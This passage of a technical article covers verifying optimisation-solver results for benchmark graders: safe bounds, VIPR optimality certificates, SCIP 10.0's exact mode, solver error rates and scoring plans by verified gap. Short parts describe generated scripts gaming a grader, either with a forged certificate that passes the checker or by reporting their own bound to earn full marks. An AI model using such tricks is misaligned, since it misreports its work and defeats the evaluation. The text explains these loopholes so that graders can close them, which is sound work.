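The four-machine problem has a short proof too, but it splits into two cases. Suppose the factory uses machine A and pays its set-up fee of 1,000 yuan. Each of the 2,000 units costs at least 20 yuan to make, except on C, where a unit costs 16. C can make 1,200 units, so it saves at most 4,800 yuan, or 4,000 after its own set-up fee. The total cost is therefore at least

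1,000 + 2,000 × 20 − 4,000 = 37,000

If the factory doesn't use A, every unit not made on C costs at least 24 yuan. The same argument gives a minimum of 48,000 − 8,800 = 39,200 yuan. One of the two cases must hold, so no plan costs less than 37,000 yuan.

### Five ways to check an optimum

Large problems need a program to find the proof, or something weaker than a proof. A grader has five main options, listed here from weakest to strongest:

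| Check | Cost | What it shows | What it still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored reference optimum | Almost nothing | The reported cost matches the stored one | Whatever produced the reference |
| Re-solve with tighter settings | One more solve, often a slower one | The answer doesn't depend on the script's settings | The solver's code and its rounding |
| Second solver | One more solve, perhaps another licence | Two separate programs agree | Rounded arithmetic in both programs |
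| Safe bound | Little more than solving the relaxation | No plan costs less than the bound | The code that calculates the bound |
| Exact solver with an optimality certificate | About ten times an ordinary solve on average, plus the check | The exact minimum | The checker, and any step the certificate leaves out |

All five assume that the grader has stated the right problem. The options that need the most computation are more practical than they look, because the grader can prove the reference optimum once, when it builds the benchmark, and then compare thousands of scripts with the stored value.

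Re-solving with tighter settings removes the effect of a loosened tolerance, but not every numerical error. In their study of SCIP's decisions, Hoen and Gleixner repeated their runs with a feasibility tolerance of 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻⁶. On six difficult instances that had previously gone wrong, SCIP found a valid solution or ran out of time. On two others, it still returned slightly infeasible solutions. The tighter tolerance also made the searches much longer, so errors had more chances to occur.

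Solving the same problem twice can also give false reassurance. Hoen and Gleixner ran each instance a second time with its variables and constraints in a different order. These four results come from the difficult set, with costs rounded:

| Instance | Original order | Changed order | Exact result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALU10_1 | 86 | Infeasible | Infeasible |
| BERND2 | 11,209 | 11,209 | 113,091 |
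| NS1866531 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| AIM-200 | Infeasible | Infeasible | 200 |

A grader that compared the two runs would detect the problem with ALU10_1, but not the errors on the other three instances, because SCIP gave the same wrong answer for each in both runs.

A second solver is a better test, because two development teams are unlikely to make the same programming mistake. Cheung and colleagues wrote that comparing several solvers was the best many people could do at the time. Solvers do sometimes disagree. MIPLIB 2017 labels 193 instances as numerically problematic, partly because solvers gave inconsistent results when researchers compiled the collection.

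Different solvers can agree on a wrong answer because their tolerances are similar. With a big-M constant of 10,000,000, for example, the default tolerances of Gurobi, CPLEX, SCIP and HiGHS all permit a depot that costs 0.0009, so matching answers from all four would not show that the solution is optimal.

### A bound that survives rounding

A safe bound is one that holds in exact arithmetic even though the solver's numbers are slightly wrong. Hoen and Gleixner use a method that Neumaier and Shcherbina published in 2004. Suppose the problem is to minimise cᵀx subject to Ax ≥ b and ℓ ≤ x ≤ u. Take any multipliers λ that aren't negative, and let r = c − Aᵀλ be the part of the cost that the multiplied constraints don't account for. Every valid plan then satisfies

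cᵀx = λᵀAx + rᵀx ≥ λᵀb + Σᵢ min(rᵢℓᵢ, rᵢuᵢ)

The last sum uses the worst possible value for each leftover term. The inequality holds for any λ, so the solver can supply approximate multipliers. The bound is weaker if the multipliers are poor, but it is still valid.

In the depot problem, the correct multiplier for each constraint is 10, which gives a bound of 90. Suppose rounding changes the multiplier for x ≥ 9 to 10.001. Then 10.001 × 9 = 90.009, which is slightly above the relaxation's true minimum, so it isn't a valid bound. The leftover term is −0.001x. If x can be at most 100, this term can lower the cost by at most 0.1, so the safe bound is 89.909.

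The method depends on sensible limits for the variables. If the script allowed x to be as large as 1,000,000, the correction would be 1,000 and the bound would be about −910, which is too loose to be useful. With no upper limit on x, the method would give no bound.

The correction must also avoid rounding that could make the bound invalid. The grader can calculate it with fractions or, for speed, use directed rounding, as Borst and colleagues do throughout their exact solver. With directed rounding, the processor rounds each operation in the direction that keeps the result valid, so a lower bound always rounds down.

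A safe bound on the relaxation can still be far below the optimal cost. For the depot, it can't rise above 90 unless the formulation improves. To prove by branch and bound that a cost of 1000 is optimal, the solver needs a valid reason to close every branch. Hoen and Gleixner could confirm most branch closures in their tests without slow exact arithmetic: 93.8% on easy instances and 99.7% on difficult ones. On easy instances with unbounded variables, the share fell to 65.2%, and most of the remaining closures needed an exact linear-programming solve.

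### VIPR certificates

An optimality certificate records the solver's proof so that a separate program can check it. Cheung and colleagues designed a format for MIPs called VIPR, after the title of their paper. A VIPR file contains the problem, any solutions found, the claim to prove and a list of derived constraints. Each derived constraint comes with a reason, which must be one of five:

- **Linear combination:** it follows from adding multiples of earlier constraints.
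- **Rounding:** its left side must be whole, so the right side can move to the next whole number.
- **Assumption:** it states one side of a branch, such as "the factory uses A".
- **Unsplitting:** it follows from both sides of a branch, so it no longer depends on either assumption.
- **Solution:** a known solution has a certain cost, so the rest of the proof can ignore plans that cost more.

The proof for the four-machine problem shows how assumptions and unsplitting work together. In simplified form, its derived constraints are:

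| Line | Statement | Reason | Assumptions still in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The factory uses A | Assumption | Line 1 |
| 2 | Cost ≥ 37,000 | Linear combination | Line 1 |
| 3 | The factory doesn't use A | Assumption | Line 3 |
| 4 | Cost ≥ 39,200 | Linear combination | Line 3 |
| 5 | Cost ≥ 37,000 | Unsplit lines 2 and 4 | None |

A checker can read this list from top to bottom without reconstructing the search tree or using information about how the solver chose its branches. Cheung and colleagues supply a checker, viprchk, that does all its calculations in exact fractions. They also wrote a program that removes unnecessary lines from a certificate before the check.

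They tested the format on 107 instances with an exact version of SCIP. Within limits of one hour and 10 GB per certificate, SCIP solved 39 of the 57 easy instances but only 14 of the 50 difficult ones, and 17 runs across both sets reached the file limit. On the 39 easy instances it solved, solving took 48 seconds on average and checking took 11.5 seconds, and the average certificate was 10 MB after tidying and compression. Certificate size can be a poor guide to difficulty, though. One certificate shrank from 10 GB to 8 kB because the first relaxation had already proved the bound and the rest of the search only served to find the solution.

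Eifler and Gleixner's later version, described in *A Computational Status Update for Exact Rational Mixed Integer Programming* (2021), took less than a second on average to check a certificate. Writing and checking certificates together increased solving time by 104% on easy instances and 53% on difficult ones.

Certificates can also expose faulty reasoning behind a correct answer. An earlier exact solver correctly reported that one instance was infeasible. Eifler and Gleixner discovered from the certificate that the solver's argument was wrong, which they could not have found by comparing final answers.

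Very large proofs may need to be split up. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) reports a machine-checked proof of one case of Chvátal's conjecture, a mathematical claim about families of sets. Earlier researchers had solved the same case in one exact SCIP run without a certificate, and estimated that a certificate would exceed 1 TB, too much for the checker. The 2026 paper divides the problem into smaller ones, whose certificates total 14 GB. The total is smaller partly because theorems, not certificates, justify the division.

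### Certificates that fool the checker

The checker can be wrong too. Wood, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates*, constructed a false certificate that viprchk accepts. The problem is to maximise x₁ + x₂, where each variable is 0 or 1, so the correct answer is 2. The certificate lists a solution worth 1 and uses it to justify the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. This inequality is backwards, because when maximising, a solution worth 1 only lets the proof ignore solutions worth less than 1.

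Wood and colleagues think an established solver is unlikely to write such a file. The risk is greater if a grader accepts certificates directly from generated scripts, since training could reward any certificate that passes the check. A grader that runs the exact solver itself and uses a stricter checker is safer.

Wood and colleagues offer one such checker, which translates a certificate into a logical formula that is true exactly when the certificate is valid. A general-purpose logic solver then evaluates the formula. They used Why3, a system for proving that programs and definitions are correct, to verify the rules of the translation, but not every line of the C++ program that carries it out.

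### Exact solving in SCIP 10.0

SCIP 10.0, released in November 2025, is the first standard version with an exact mode for MIPs. A user sets `exact/enabled` to true before loading the problem, and sets `certificate/filename` to get a VIPR certificate. The mode has no numerical tolerances, so neither y = 0.09 nor y = 0.0000009 can count as an integer.

SCIP still does much of its work in fast floating-point arithmetic. It uses safe bounds where it can and falls back on an exact linear-programming solver when those bounds fail or when a decision is close. If one of its heuristics finds an approximate solution, SCIP fixes the integer variables at their rounded values and solves exactly for the rest.

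Hojny and colleagues explain that the certificate proves the bound only for the problem that remains after presolve. A separate certificate shows that the final solution is valid for the original problem. If presolve wrongly removed the best plan, both certificates could pass even though a better plan existed.

A grader could close this loophole by turning presolve off, but solving would take longer. In Eifler and Gleixner's tests, exact presolve reduced average solving time by 39% on easy instances and 73% on difficult ones. For problems with only yes-or-no variables and whole-number data, a different method can certify the presolve steps.

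SCIP's developers provide a C++ checker. Other researchers have formally verified a more rigorous checker in HOL4, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. A grader who uses the verified checker doesn't have to trust SCIP's code for the part of the solve that the certificate covers.

Hojny and colleagues say that logging and checking a proof takes no longer than solving the problem. Exact solving itself is the larger expense. They compared exact SCIP with two ordinary versions on the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set, using three random seeds and a two-hour limit:

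| | Exact | Ordinary, with the same features as exact | Ordinary, default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs solved | 161 | 235 | 342 |
| Average time on the 153 runs that all three solved | 798 s | 223 s | 118 s |
| Average time on the 350 runs that at least one solved | 2,731 s | 1,059 s | 255 s |

Exact SCIP was therefore about 7 times slower than default SCIP on the runs that all three versions solved, and about 11 times slower on the larger group. Hojny and colleagues put the slowdown at about 10 times, but warn that it varies enormously between problems. Exactness accounts for only part of the slowdown, because exact SCIP was about 3 to 4 times slower when both versions had the same features. The rest comes from techniques that the exact mode doesn't yet support.

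This slowdown is acceptable for many benchmark tasks. If default SCIP solves a small MIP in a tenth of a second, a tenfold slowdown means one second, and the grader runs the check only once per task. The slowdown is much less practical for industrial problems that already take an hour.

### How often an ordinary "optimal" is wrong

Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how often ordinary solvers make mistakes at their default tolerances. Hoen and Gleixner's study gives direct evidence, because it checks how SCIP reached its answers as well as the answers themselves. SCIP could wrongly accept a plan, declare a branch infeasible, or discard a branch as unable to improve on the best plan found so far. It could also accept a valid plan but stop searching that branch too early.

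On the easy set, 51 of the 57 runs finished within three hours. Two of those runs contained wrong decisions, which did not materially affect either answer. SCIP closed nearly 20 million branches across the set, about 40 of them wrongly, and almost all of those errors were in a single run.

Results on the difficult set were much worse. Only 31 of the 50 runs finished, and 11 of those were free of wrong decisions. In at least ten, the final result was materially wrong. Nine of the ten reported a solution that was impossible in exact arithmetic, so a grader that rounded the whole-number variables and checked the solution exactly would have rejected it. The other was AIM-200, which SCIP reported as infeasible although its optimum is 200, so there was no solution to check.

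These sets can't be used to estimate an error rate for solvers in general, because earlier researchers picked the instances for being easy or numerically difficult. Even 51 randomly chosen runs with no material error would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 6%. Hoen and Gleixner also turned off most of SCIP's default techniques, including cutting planes, which are extra constraints that tighten the relaxation. Those techniques shorten the search but add calculations, so the error rate with default settings could be higher or lower.

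The SCIP 10.0 report contains later, weaker evidence about full versions of the solver. When Hojny and colleagues compared versions 10.0 and 9.0, they excluded 1 of 1,047 runs on linear MIPs and 36 of 845 on nonlinear problems because the results were numerically inconsistent. Consistent answers can still be wrong, as BERND2 showed, so these counts probably miss some errors.

The results suggest that an "optimal" status is rarely materially wrong on small, well-scaled linear MIPs solved with default settings, probably in well under one in a hundred cases. Li and colleagues found faulty formulations among matching answers much more often than that. A grader could therefore use an ordinary solver for most tasks and reserve exact solving for those with very large coefficients, conflicting results or a claim of infeasibility.

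### Scoring a plan by its verified gap

If a proof of optimality would take too long, the grader can still score a plan fairly. It checks the plan, recalculates its cost P and divides a proven lower bound D by that cost. With positive costs, the score D/P is 1 when the plan is proven optimal and lower when there is a gap. Here are four examples:

| Valid plan | Cost | Bound | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
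| Search that stopped at 105 | 105 | 100 | 0.952 |
| Four machines, using C and A | 37,000 | 36,889 | 0.997 |
| Four machines, using C and B | 40,120 | 36,889 | 0.919 |
| Depot open | 1000 | 90 | 0.09 |

The four-machine and depot bounds come from the relaxations. The plan that uses C and A is optimal, but the relaxation bound proves only that it is within about 0.3% of the minimum. Opening the depot is also optimal, but it scores very low because the bound is weak. If the grader replaces x ≤ 100y with x ≤ 9y, which rules out no plan worth considering, the bound rises to 1000 and the score to 1.

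The grader should use the same bound for every script that attempts a task. A weak bound then lowers all the scores without changing their order. Scores from different tasks are comparable only if the bounds are similarly tight.

The bound must come from the grader. Otherwise, a script that returns a plan costing 105 could report a bound of 105 and receive full marks. An ordinary solver's bound may be good enough for routine scoring, but a safe bound or a certificate gives stronger evidence. An exact solve can be useful even if it stops early, because a VIPR certificate can prove that the optimum lies within a range. Cheung and colleagues used viprchk to verify the bounds in certificates from such unfinished runs.

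This scoring method also removes the incentive to loosen the gap when time is short. A script that stops at a time limit and one that stops at a 5% gap get the same mark for the same plan, because the mark does not depend on the status or the script's own bound.

If a task asks for a proven minimum, the grader should report the verified gap separately from the verdict on optimality. For the plan that uses C and A, a grader that has only the relaxation's bound would record "valid, within 0.3% of the minimum, optimality not proved".
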